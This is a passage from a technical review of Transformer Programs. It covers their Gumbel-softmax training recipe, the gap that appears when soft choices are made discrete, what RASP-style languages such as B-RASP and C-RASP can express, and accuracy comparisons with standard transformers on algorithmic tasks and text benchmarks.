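### The recipe for Transformer Programs

Friedman and colleagues use the ordinary version. They give every gate m logits and every predicate row k logits, so 70 numbers stand in for the 134 million settings of the head with m = 2 and k = 8. All the logits together, written Φ, define a probability distribution over programs. Training minimises the expected loss of a program θ drawn from it:

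L(Φ) = E_{θ ∼ p(θ|Φ)} E_{(w, y) ∼ D} [−log p(y | w; θ)]

Here w is an input from the training data D, y is its correct answer, and the term in brackets is small when the program gives that answer a high probability. There are too many programs to average over, so each training step samples one relaxed program and runs it on a batch of 512 examples. The resulting gradient updates both the logits and the ordinary weights of the classifier and feed-forward layers.

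The samples are blends of programs, and a blend can reach a lower loss than any single program. Training can therefore reduce the loss by spreading probability over several programs. This wouldn't be possible if each sample were a single program, because for any given set of ordinary weights, an average of losses can't be lower than the loss of the best program.

The optimiser is Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.05, compared with 0.0003 for the standard transformers in the same experiments. Training lasts 250 epochs, or passes through the data, and the temperature falls geometrically from 3.0 to 0.01, by about 2.3 per cent per epoch. The temperature passes 1 around epoch 48 and reaches 0.17 halfway through, so the choices are fairly sharp throughout the second half of training.

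Hard attention contains another argmax, which chooses the position to copy from. Friedman and colleagues relax it with a Gumbel-softmax over the attention scores. Early in training, this spreads attention over many positions. If one of eight positions has a score of 1 and the others have 0, then at τ = 3 the match gets a weight of e^(1/3)/(e^(1/3) + 7), or about 17 per cent, ignoring the noise and the preference for nearby positions. An even spread would give it 12.5 per cent. The head therefore averages over the whole sequence at this stage, which the finished program can't do.

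Friedman and colleagues chose these settings after preliminary experiments on the algorithmic tasks. A model took five to fifteen minutes to train on a single graphics card, and for each configuration they again kept the best of five random starts. Lai-Dang and colleagues argue that the Gumbel-softmax often gets stuck on poor programs, and they later combined it with a variant called Gumbel-Sparsemax.

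### When making the choices discrete changes the answer

The discretisation gap is the change in performance from the soft model to the hard model. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, defines it as the hard model's expected loss minus the soft model's.

A toy case shows how the gap can arise. Suppose a head's value gate gives weight 0.6 to a variable A and 0.4 to a variable B, each of which is either 0 or 1, and the task is to decide whether A and B differ. The head's output then places a weight of 0.6A + 0.4B on the value 1:

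| A | B | Soft output | Do A and B differ? | Output after argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 1 |

A later feed-forward layer can solve the task by returning "yes" whenever the head's soft output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The argmax then sets the weight of A to 1 and the weight of B to 0. The head's output is always 0 or 1, so the later layer always returns "no". If the four cases are equally common, accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Retraining the later layer wouldn't help if this head is its only source of information about B.

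A choice between two values should carry one bit of information, but here the blend distinguishes four cases. Maddison and colleagues warned of this problem in 2016. They showed that a relaxed choice among n options can't concentrate around an in-between blend once the temperature is 1/(n − 1) or lower, and they offered that limit as a cautious guideline. For n = 8 the limit is 1/7, which the Transformer Program temperature schedule reaches around epoch 133.

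Annealing therefore works against the blend in the toy case. At τ = 0.01, a gate with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 puts more than 90 per cent of the weight on a single variable in about 99 draws out of 100. The later layer no longer reliably receives both variables, so the loss rises. But by then most gradients for the gate are close to zero, so training may not reach another solution. The damage can be severe in a real Transformer Program. Lee and colleagues measured 90.50 per cent sequence accuracy for a soft addition model partway through training and 14.16 per cent for the program extracted from it.

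### The same gap in logic gate networks

Logic gate networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. They classify images with Boolean operations such as AND and OR, and training selects one of the 16 possible functions of two bits for each unit. The usual method trains a softmax mixture of all 16, without Gumbel noise, then keeps the most probable function.

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Making the choices discrete lowered accuracy by about 3 per cent, and the drop was larger in deeper networks. In a 12-layer network, 49.81 per cent of the units had not converged to one function, and their probabilities were still about as spread out as in an untrained network. The drop was small on simpler image sets, such as handwritten digits.

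Adding Gumbel noise and a straight-through estimator reduced the gap by 98 per cent and left no unit unsettled. The noise alone narrowed the gap, and adding the estimator narrowed it further but slowed training slightly. Transformer Programs are also trained with Gumbel noise, but they compute with blends of the options during training, so their method resembles the noise-only version.

Yousefi and colleagues also compared nine fixed temperatures. With a straight-through estimator, the temperature affects only the gradients, so this test separates the effect of gradient quality from that of computing with blends of choices. Final accuracy stayed between 54.6 and 57.5 per cent for temperatures from 0.01 to 1 and fell to 48.0 per cent at 2. Training was fastest at 0.25, coming within one percentage point of its best accuracy after 440,000 steps, compared with 972,000 at 0.01.

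An argmax can also keep a function that fits the mixture poorly. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit with weight 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A or B". For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the unit outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to "A or B". The argmax keeps "A", which outputs 0 for 01 instead of 1.

In that example the weights are spread out, but Gerlach proved that the problem can remain even when every choice is nearly certain, so a low temperature doesn't guarantee a good program. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 1,000 units, and the correct total is 10. If each unit has a 99 per cent probability of being the constant 0 and a 1 per cent probability of being the constant 1, the soft model outputs 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which is correct. The argmax turns every unit into 0, so the total becomes 0.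 A correct discrete network exists, with ten units set to 1, but looking at each unit separately can't reveal which ten to change.

Gerlach also tested fixing the network's choices before training ends, so that the remaining weights can adapt to them. On CIFAR-10, fixing every gate at once and then continuing to train gave 66.4 per cent accuracy in one small network, compared with 64.6 per cent when the argmax was applied only at the end. Two other networks gained 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points. A more elaborate method, which fixed each gate when its predicted effect on the loss was favourable, did no better overall than fixing them all at once.

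## What the restricted language can and cannot express

A Transformer Program may fail at a task because its restrictions allow no correct program, or because training doesn't find one that exists. Lee and colleagues call the first a problem of expressivity and the second a problem of trainability. Most of the theory is about expressivity, though one conjecture connects expressivity with what standard transformers learn.

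Theorists usually describe tasks as formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. A model recognises the language if it accepts exactly the strings in the set, at every length. The algorithmic tasks for Transformer Programs use inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. With this limit, a correct program always exists if its lookup tables can read enough variables, so the practical question is how large a correct program has to be.

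### Why hard attention cannot compute parity

In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that a transformer with only hard attention cannot compute parity, that is, whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s.

For example, suppose that each head copies from the nearest earlier position that fits its rule, that the model has no position numbers, and that the input is a string of 1s. At first every position holds the same value. In the first layer, only position 1 can become different, because it has nothing before it and every other position has a 1 before it. In the next layer, position 2 can become different too, because only position 1 comes before it. Each layer adds at most one such position, so after L layers all positions beyond the Lth hold identical values. The model therefore gives the same answer for L + 1 ones as for L + 2, even though one of these numbers is odd and the other is even.

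In theory, softmax attention does not have this limit. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) notes that researchers have built softmax transformers that compute parity, but that transformers don't learn it in practice.

Transformer Programs also have numerical heads. For inputs of up to eight symbols, one such head can count the 1s, and a nine-entry table can turn the count into "odd" or "even". Hahn's limit therefore applies only to the purely categorical version, and only if a single program has to work for inputs of every length.

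### B-RASP and looking things up

Yang, Chiang and Angluin worked out exactly which languages hard attention can recognise. They used B-RASP (Boolean RASP), a dialect in which every variable is true or false at each position. An attention operation searches left or right for a position that meets a condition and returns a true-or-false value from there, or a default if it finds none.

One of their programs accepts strings of balanced brackets nested at most two deep. In simplified notation, with every search stopping at the nearest match, it reads:

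```
after_open   = look left  for any position:      is it "("?  else false
before_close = look right for any position:      is it ")"?  else false
paired       = (open and before_close) or (close and after_open)
left_open    = look left  for an unpaired one:   is it "("?  else false
right_close  = look right for an unpaired one:   is it ")"?  else false
ok           = paired or (open and right_close) or (close and left_open)
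accept       = no position where ok is false
```

In "(()())", the program pairs position 2 with 3 and position 4 with 5. It then pairs the outer brackets and accepts the string. In "((()))", it pairs only the two innermost brackets. It rejects the string because the first bracket's nearest unpaired neighbour on the right is another opening bracket. Each extra level of nesting needs more operations, and no B-RASP program handles every depth.

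B-RASP is equivalent to a transformer with hard attention and no position numbers, in which each position sees only the positions on one side of it and never itself. Both recognise exactly the star-free languages, those that can be built from single symbols using "or", "not" and joining strings end to end, without a repeat operator. For example, the repetitions of "ab" form a star-free language, because they are the strings that don't start with b, don't end with a, and contain neither "aa" nor "bb". The strings made only of a's, with an even number of them, do not form a star-free language.

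The conversion works in both directions because hard attention copies values without averaging them. With a vocabulary of three symbols, each position starts with one of three vectors. After a layer with one head, its vector depends only on its own old vector and the one it copied, if any, so there are at most 3 × 4 = 12 possibilities. The maximum rises to 156 after two layers and 24,492 after three. The number of possible vectors is always finite, so a program can describe the network exactly, but the program soon becomes too long to read.

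Small design choices change what hard attention can do. If the position numbers repeat in a fixed cycle, the model can recognise strings made up only of an even number of a's, but it still can't compute parity when other symbols come in between. When several positions match, always choosing the leftmost limits the model to a smaller class of languages, according to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026). Transformer Programs choose the nearest match, which is the rightmost one under a causal mask.

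### C-RASP and counting

Yang and Chiang introduced C-RASP, or counting RASP, in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024). A C-RASP program counts how many positions so far have some property, adds and subtracts counts, and compares them. It compiles into a standard transformer with softmax attention. Balanced brackets of any depth need only a few lines:

```
opens   = number of "(" so far
closes  = number of ")" so far
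bad     = closes > opens
accept  = (opens == closes) and (number of bad positions so far == 0)
```

On the input "())(" the variables take these values:

| Input | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opens` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| `closes` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `bad` | F | F | **T** | F |
| `accept` | F | T | F | F |

The totals agree at the end, but the program rejects the string because the third bracket closed something that was never open.

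C-RASP can count, but it can't look up the most recent symbol of a given kind. B-RASP needs one lookup to recognize strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. These strings model a memory cell, where e means "leave the contents alone". *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no C-RASP program can recognize them, even with some added information about positions. Transformer Programs can both look things up and count, so neither B-RASP nor C-RASP describes them exactly.

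*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) also proves that C-RASP programs of depth k are equivalent to k-layer softmax transformers that round every number to a fixed precision except inside the attention sums. The paper's test languages consist of alternating blocks of a's and b's, as in "aabbba", which has three blocks. It proves that a model with k layers can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. Trained transformers mostly followed this pattern. A one-layer model reached 100 per cent accuracy on three blocks and 22 per cent on four, while a three-layer model reached 100 per cent on five and 37 per cent on six. A ten-layer model can in theory handle twelve blocks, but the trained one reached only 62 per cent.

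C-RASP can't express everything that softmax transformers can learn. It can compare only sums of counts, so it can't check whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), trained softmax transformers scored between 94 and 97 per cent on a generalisation test for this task and versions of it with third and fourth powers.

### RASP-L and longer inputs

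A model trained on short inputs sometimes works on longer ones and sometimes fails completely. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used RASP-L to try to predict which will happen. RASP-L is a version of RASP limited to operations they expected a transformer to learn easily. Its variables are small whole numbers, and a program may compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but may not do other arithmetic with them. This rules out the three-line RASP program for reversing a string, which computes `length - 1 - indices`. The reason for the restriction is that a transformer has to learn its position vectors from the input lengths in its training data, and vectors that support subtraction up to position 20 may not support it at position 50.

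RASP-L can express counting from one number to another, such as from 2 to 5. To choose each output, the program finds the latest start marker and reads the two numbers after it, then checks the latest symbol. If that symbol is the marker that ends the prompt, the program outputs the lower number. If it is the upper number, the program stops. Otherwise, the program adds one to it and outputs the result. These steps are the same for every length.

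Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to handle longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution has a simple RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs.

They tested this on four tasks that they had a short program for and three that they could not write one for. Models trained to count over sequences of 60 or more tokens were nearly perfect up to 150 tokens. Copying worked at length 50 after training up to 40 when every token was different, because an induction head is enough for that, but failed when the string had only two symbols. On parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five tokens longer than in training.

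Zhou and colleagues improved performance on addition by changing its format. They labelled matching digits with the same letter, which removes the need for position arithmetic, and asked for the answer's last digit first, so that each carry depends only on what the model has just written. Most models trained on more than 40 digits then solved 50-digit problems perfectly, including those with the longest possible chains of carries. This is better evidence for the conjecture than the original comparison, because they used the conjecture to choose the changes in advance. But the evidence concerns only the models' behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained weights contain the RASP-L program.

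Failing to write a program for a task doesn't prove that none exists. Huang, Yang and colleagues addressed this by replacing RASP-L with C-RASP plus two kinds of position information, one that repeats periodically and one that covers only nearby positions. They imagined a learner that picks, from all transformers that are correct up to length n/2, one that is close to the simplest by a particular measure. If the task has a program in this extended version of C-RASP, the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n, once n is large enough.

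They also proved that the dialect cannot express two tasks: copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers. In a model of this kind, the second half of an input can receive only about C × log N bits of information about the first half, where N is the length of each half and C is fixed. Copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000 bits of information. Since log₂ 1,000 is about 10, C would have to be about 100. For a million bits, C would have to be about 50,000, so no fixed model works at every length. Zhou and colleagues' success with addition doesn't contradict this, because their letters change the task.

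Huang, Yang and colleagues studied 17 regular languages, which are languages that a finite automaton can recognise. They found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Standard transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to length 150 on the 13 languages with programs, but failed to do so on the other four.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues then found an algorithm that decides whether C-RASP can express any given regular language. The answer can differ between similar languages. C-RASP can express the strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but not those built from "ab" and "aabb". With "aabb", the a's lead by one after both "a" and "aab", but the next letter can be an a only after "a". A program that counts how often the lead has risen from 0 to 1 and subtracts how often it has risen from 1 to 2 cannot reliably tell these cases apart, because the total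 grows by 1 with every "ab" block. With "bbaa", the corresponding total for the b's returns to zero after every block.

The experiments covered 125 languages, with models trained on strings up to length 50 and tested on strings up to length 500. Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond the training lengths for the languages in C-RASP but quickly collapsed for the others. For each language, the researchers tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five models that fitted the training lengths perfectly. The main comparison uses the best of the five, so an ordinary training run may do worse.

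The guarantees for C\*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP described in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), still assume an idealised learner. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general method can compute how long the training inputs must be to guarantee length generalisation on a C-RASP task, though bounds exist for some restricted classes.

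All these results on longer inputs concern standard transformers. A Transformer Program often has a rule that lists positions one by one, with no branch for positions beyond the training length.

### The cost of matching one value at a time

A person writing a sorting program in RASP would normally count, for each number, how many others are smaller, and use the count as that number's place in the output. A single attention head in a Transformer Program cannot express this "less than" comparison because each query value may match only one key value.

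A model can work around the restriction. In the memory-cell task, a head has to find the nearest symbol that is either a or b. A feed-forward layer can first put a and b into one category, and a head in the next layer can then search for that category, but this requires an extra layer.

Friedman and colleagues considered letting each query value match any set of key values instead of exactly one. Each row of the predicate matrix then has 2ᵏ options instead of k, or 256 instead of 8 when k = 8. They gave no figures but reported that, in preliminary experiments, these models performed about as well as the originals and were harder to understand. This is some evidence that the one-to-one rule was not what limited accuracy.

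They also discussed score-based attention, in which a head ranks the possible keys and attends to the highest-ranked one present. This would help with brackets, where a head may need the most recent opening bracket at the same depth. But each branch of the code would have to rank all k key values instead of naming one, and with k = 8 there are 40,320 possible rankings. The reader would also learn less from seeing where a head attends, since the choice depends on which higher-ranked keys are missing from the input.

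### Programs built by hand

Lee and colleagues wrote correct Transformer Programs by hand for seven tasks. V is the number of different symbols, and n is the number of digits in each number to be added:

| Task | Layers | Categorical heads per layer | Numerical heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversal | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sorting | 3 | 0 | V |
| Brackets, one type | 6 | 1 | 2 |
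| Brackets, two types | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Addition | n + 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Frequency ranking | 2 | V | V |

Without "less than", sorting requires a larger transformer. Weiss and colleagues' RASP program needs two layers with one head each, while the program in the restricted language needs three layers and a numerical head for every symbol.

The addition program sorts the columns into three kinds. A column whose digits add up to more than 9 always produces a carry, and one below 9 never does. A column that adds up to exactly 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. In 358 + 647, the units add up to 15 and produce a carry, while the tens and hundreds both add up to 9, so the carry has to travel from the units through the tens and hundreds to give 1005. The hand-built program moves the carry one column per layer, which takes n layers for n-digit numbers. Two more layers gather the digits and combine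 the carries with the column sums, so two-digit numbers need 4 layers and twenty-digit numbers need 22.

Lee and colleagues don't claim that this is the smallest possible program, and a richer language could shorten it. If each position already held one column's sum, a single B-RASP operation could find every incoming carry. For each column, it would select the nearest column to the right whose sum isn't 9 and check whether that sum is above 9. A Transformer Program's head can't do this directly when attention runs in both directions, because its nearest match may be on the left.

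Frequency ranking lists the different symbols from most to least common, and ties go to the symbol that appeared earlier. For 5, 4, 5, 4, 1 the answer is 5, 4, 1. Here, too, the program needs a "less than" comparison to decide which symbol came first. The hand-built version uses one very large lookup table instead. Its heads find each symbol's count and first position, and the table maps these and the output position to the answer.

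The table grows roughly as Nⱽ, where N is the input length. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, N was at most 8, including the start marker, and V was 6, so the table would have up to about 8⁶ = 262,144 entries. If N and V were both 16, as in Friedman and colleagues' harder tasks, it would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Lee and colleagues don't claim that no smaller solution exists.

These programs prove that the language can express correct solutions, within fixed input lengths, to several tasks on which training fails, including reversal, bracket checking, addition and frequency ranking, but not that the trained models were large enough to hold those solutions. With six symbols, the frequency-ranking table takes 13 input variables, whereas the tables in Friedman and colleagues' models take two. The failure on reversal is more clearly a failure of training, because Friedman and colleagues wrote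 a program for it that needs only two layers, one head in each and one two-input table.

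## Accuracy compared with standard transformers

Hand-built programs solve most of the standard test tasks correctly, but trained models may still perform worse. Most of the evidence comparing trained Transformer Programs with standard transformers comes from seven algorithmic tasks and five text benchmarks that Friedman and colleagues used in 2023, and from later reruns of those experiments.

### Seven small tasks

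Friedman and colleagues used the seven tasks from Weiss and colleagues' work on RASP. For each task they generated 20,000 different inputs, using 16,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing between models and 2,000 for the final test. Inputs had at most 16 tokens in the two bracket tasks, and at most eight tokens from a vocabulary of eight in the others. The models had two or three layers, each with four or eight heads and two or four lookup tables. The figures below come from the best configuration and the best of five random starts, so they show what the method can reach rather than its typical performance.

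All the figures are token accuracies, the percentage of individual output symbols that are correct. In the bracket tasks, the model labels each position by whether the string so far is balanced, could still become balanced, or is already invalid. The last two columns show results from reruns of the original method, one by Lai-Dang and colleagues and one by Sochirca and colleagues, who left out the bracket tasks.

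| Task | Friedman and colleagues | Lai-Dang and colleagues | Sochirca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.74 | 99.74 |
| Histogram | 100.0 | 99.94 | 99.95 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 66.78 | 64.11 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69 | 76.44 | 82.07 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.69 | – |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09 | 97.98 | – |

Five of the seven original results are above 99 per cent, and most of the table reproduces well except for double histogram, where both reruns scored more than 30 points below the original. Sochirca and colleagues suspected unreported changes to the settings, but the random start could also explain the gap. Lee and colleagues reached 98.41 per cent on this task in a larger search. When they counted only completely correct answers, their five random starts ranged from 32.0 to 97.5 per cent.

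A wider search by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, gave broadly similar results. They tried one to four layers, up to 16 heads and up to eight lookup tables per layer. Their smallest model reached perfect accuracy on histogram, and a single-layer model did so on sorting, where Friedman and colleagues' best model had three layers. Adding heads usually helped a little, but adding layers made little difference except on frequency ranking.

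High scores on tasks this small are also less impressive than they look. The start and end markers take up part of the length and vocabulary, so sorting and reversal in Lee and colleagues' version use at most six values drawn from five symbols. There are only 19,530 such inputs, fewer than the 20,000 examples in the standard recipe. A model can therefore see most of the possible inputs in training, and the held-out ones differ little from them.

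### The gap on larger tasks

Friedman and colleagues also trained standard transformers on the same tasks, again with two or three layers and four or eight heads. They then made the tasks harder, first raising the maximum length from 8 to 16, then raising the vocabulary size to 16 as well.

The two kinds of model had roughly similar widths. The standard transformers had a residual stream of 256 numbers. The largest Transformer Program in the search ends with 26 categorical and 13 numerical variables, which take 221 columns when k = 8 and 429 when k = 16. The training schedules differed more. A standard transformer, trained in batches of 50 examples for up to 100 epochs, could receive 32,000 updates, compared with about 7,800 for a Transformer Program. Friedman and colleagues also kept the version of the standard transformer from the epoch with the best validation results. A Transformer Program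 can't benefit from this in the same way, because its choices are not yet discrete for much of training.

Friedman and colleagues' abstract describes their models, called Transformer Programs, as "performing on par with standard Transformers of comparable size". That description fits their text results better than their algorithmic results, since they report that standard transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks. Both kinds of model got worse as these tasks grew, but the Transformer Programs got worse much faster, and in the hardest setting the gap exceeded 50 percentage points.

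Sochirca and colleagues' rerun gives exact figures for the decline, though without standard transformers beside them. They kept the numbers of layers, heads and lookup tables that had worked best on the small tasks:

| Task | Vocabulary 8, length 8 | Vocabulary 8, length 16 | Vocabulary 16, length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.74 | 62.84 | 42.06 |
| Histogram | 99.95 | 99.92 | 99.93 |
| Double histogram | 64.11 | 81.74 | 71.30 |
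| Sorting | 99.98 | 99.12 | 88.09 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.07 | 74.75 | 53.76 |

Reversal loses the most accuracy, although a correct program for it needs only two layers with one head each. The gap would be more than 50 points if a standard transformer still reverses 16-token strings almost perfectly, as Weiss and colleagues' two-layer models did in their own tests. Oosterlaar and colleagues' reversal models also failed at lengths of up to 40, even on their training data.

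The measured gap also depends on how strong the standard transformers are. Lai-Dang and colleagues trained their own and found them worse at sorting than their modified Transformer Programs at all three sizes. At the hardest size, the modified programs scored 87.6 per cent. Sochirca and colleagues got about the same score from the unmodified design, but in Friedman and colleagues' comparison the standard transformer was more accurate than that design at sorting, so the two groups' standard transformers can't have been equally strong. The 50-point figure comes from a single set of experiments, and nobody has repeated that comparison with a carefully matched training budget.

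Oosterlaar and colleagues added a task, summing numbers with one or two digits, and judged their results similar to those of small standard transformers in an earlier study of arithmetic. The comparison is weak because, as Lee and colleagues later found, the program that generated the data allowed only one digit in the second number. It also treated each whole answer as one token, so the model never had to produce separate digits.

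### An advantage on counting tasks

The standard transformer was not more accurate than the restricted model on the histogram tasks. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the restricted model starts with an advantage because its numerical attention has counting built in.

The experiment without numerical variables supports this explanation, since accuracy dropped sharply only on the three tasks that depend on counts. It rose slightly on three of the other four.

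The restricted model does well on histograms partly because its designers supplied the operation the task requires. Its success therefore doesn't show that a RASP-like language suits counting problems in general. Even with numerical heads, the model is less accurate on frequency ranking than on the other six tasks, since it must also sort the counts and break ties by position.

### Text benchmarks

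On text, the restricted model did better than the standard transformer in several cases. The main test was CoNLL-2003, in which a model must mark the names of people, organisations, places and other entities in Reuters news sentences. It has 14,041 training sentences. Friedman and colleagues used only sentences of up to about 30 words and replaced every word outside their 10,000-word vocabulary with an "unknown" token. Both models started from the same pretrained word vectors (GloVe) and had no other pretraining.

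Precision is the percentage of names marked by the model that are correct, recall is the percentage of true names that the model finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The unigram baseline ignores context and gives each word its most common label in the training data. The last column shows Lai-Dang and colleagues' rerun.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
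| Unigram baseline | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 | – |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 | 66.6 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 75.8 |

The Transformer Program did better almost entirely because of its higher recall. It found 71.8 per cent of the names, compared with 62.7 per cent for the standard transformer, at nearly the same precision. The rerun gave a similar result for the Transformer Program and an even worse one for the standard transformer.

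The more constrained model may do better because it overfits less. About 14,000 sentences are few for a standard transformer that starts with only word vectors, and a head that can only copy one category from another position has less capacity to memorise them. The small vocabulary may also matter. Many names are rare words that the model receives only as "unknown", so it has to rely on the neighbouring words, and a Transformer Program can easily express copying a category from the previous word.

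The simpler explanation is that the standard transformer was poorly trained. In 2023 it beat the context-free unigram baseline by 4.3 points, and in the rerun it would have beaten that baseline by only 0.4. A well-trained model that can read the whole sentence should do much better. The search also favoured the restricted model, trying 54 combinations of settings for it and 18 for the standard transformer, although Friedman and colleagues could again pick the standard transformer's best epoch. They didn't vary the amount of training data or add pretraining, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

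The four classification benchmarks ask for one label per text. TREC sorts questions into six types, MR labels film reviews as positive or negative, Subj separates subjective from objective sentences, and AG News assigns news texts to four topics. The word-count baseline is a naive Bayes classifier, which ignores word order. All figures are percentages of correct labels:

| Model | TREC | MR | Subj | AG News |
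|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, 2023 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Standard transformer, 2023 | 88.6 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Transformer Program, 2023 | 85.6 | 77.9 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| Standard transformer, rerun | 83.4 | 75.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| Transformer Program, rerun | 84.2 | 77.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 |

In the 2023 study, the standard transformer scored higher than the convertible one on TREC and AG News and slightly lower on the other two datasets. In Lai-Dang and colleagues' rerun, it scored lower on all four. Its TREC score dropped by 5.2 points between the two studies, more than the difference between the two kinds of model in either study, so these results don't reliably show which kind is more accurate.

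The word-count baseline did better than the standard transformer on MR and Subj and came within half a point of the Transformer Program, so these two benchmarks are weak tests of a model's use of word order or context. Both transformers beat the baseline by a wide margin only on TREC.

All five benchmarks date from between 2000 and 2015 and are easy for current language models. Pretrained models had passed an F1 of 90 on CoNLL-2003 by 2018, though on the full data, without the limits on sentence length and vocabulary. The text experiments show that the restriction lowers accuracy only slightly when both models are small and have a modest training set. They don't show how much accuracy it would take away from a model that could benefit from large-scale pretraining.

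### Whole answers instead of single symbols

Token accuracy gives credit for partly correct answers. A sorting answer with one wrong number out of six scores 83 per cent. In October 2026 Lee and colleagues therefore also measured sequence accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every scored position is right. They trained 2,160 models, one for each combination of nine tasks, 48 configurations and five random starts. The tasks were the original seven and two versions of addition, one of which puts a letter before each digit as a hint to its place. For addition they first corrected the faulty data generator.

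These are the models they selected for each task, before any changes to the training data:

| Task | Whole answers right (%) | Single symbols right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100 | 100 |
| Histogram | 100 | 100 |
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.96 |
| Brackets, one type | 98.60 | 99.89 |
| Double histogram | 97.45 | 98.41 |
| Brackets, two types | 95.75 | 99.35 |
| Addition with hints | 39.66 | 91.52 |
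| Frequency ranking | 16.45 | 82.89 |
| Addition | 2.73 | 75.12 |

The choice of measure matters little for the first six tasks, but it determines whether the model seems to work on the last three. The addition program, for example, got three in four symbols right, but fewer than 3% of its answers were completely correct.

Much of the difference between per-symbol and whole-answer accuracy is simple arithmetic. In frequency ranking, 17.11 per cent of the symbols are wrong, so an answer with seven scored positions contains about 1.2 errors on average, and few answers are fully correct. Errors can also cluster in the same answers, which leaves more of the others fully correct. With two types of bracket, independent errors at the observed rate would leave about 91 per cent of the 15-label answers fully correct, but the actual figure was 95.75 per cent. One likely reason is that a string stays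 invalid after its first violation, so a program that misses that violation tends to get several labels wrong in the same answer.

The scoring rules inflate token accuracy further. In frequency ranking and addition, the answer is often shorter than the input, so filler symbols occupy the unused positions, and the inherited scoring method counts them as ordinary symbols. For 47 + 28, the correct output is 7, 5 and three fillers. A program that answers 65 gets four of the five positions right and scores 80 per cent. In the addition task with hints, the letters also count, although they follow a fixed order that does not depend on the sum.

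Which model is best can depend on the measure. Lee and colleagues chose their frequency-ranking model by token accuracy. Its sequence accuracy was 16.45 per cent, but another random start reached 19.1 per cent. For addition, three of the five random starts produced no fully correct answers on the test set. Changes to the training data later raised several of these scores considerably. A model with a perfect score on a sample can still fail on other inputs.

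Lee and colleagues trained no standard transformers, so their grid doesn't show how using sequence accuracy would change the comparison. A standard transformer with 83 per cent token accuracy on frequency ranking might well have low sequence accuracy too. Sequence accuracy could also be much lower than the token accuracy reported earlier for larger tasks. A 16-token sorting input holds up to 14 values. At the 88.09 per cent token accuracy that Sochirca and colleagues measured, only about one full-length list in six would be sorted correctly if errors were independent.

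### The cost of sparse weights, and the question of scale

Another way to make a transformer readable by design is to force most of its weights to zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained this way to predict Python code, the sparsest of which kept about one weight in a thousand. On 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the part of the network needed for the task was about 16 times smaller than in a standard model with the same pretraining loss. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation, in training and in use, than standard models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the models easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Larger models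 improved this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. The models don't convert into code as Transformer Programs do, and fully explaining each circuit that Gao and colleagues studied in this way took about a day of a researcher's work.

Sparsity does not make every remaining weight easy to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when each sampled weight matters, then tested the rules on new text. The rules passed for about 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two standard ones. One of the sparse models has an output layer without the sparsity restriction, which recovers some of the lost ability. Transformer Programs make a similar compromise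 by leaving their final classifier unrestricted.

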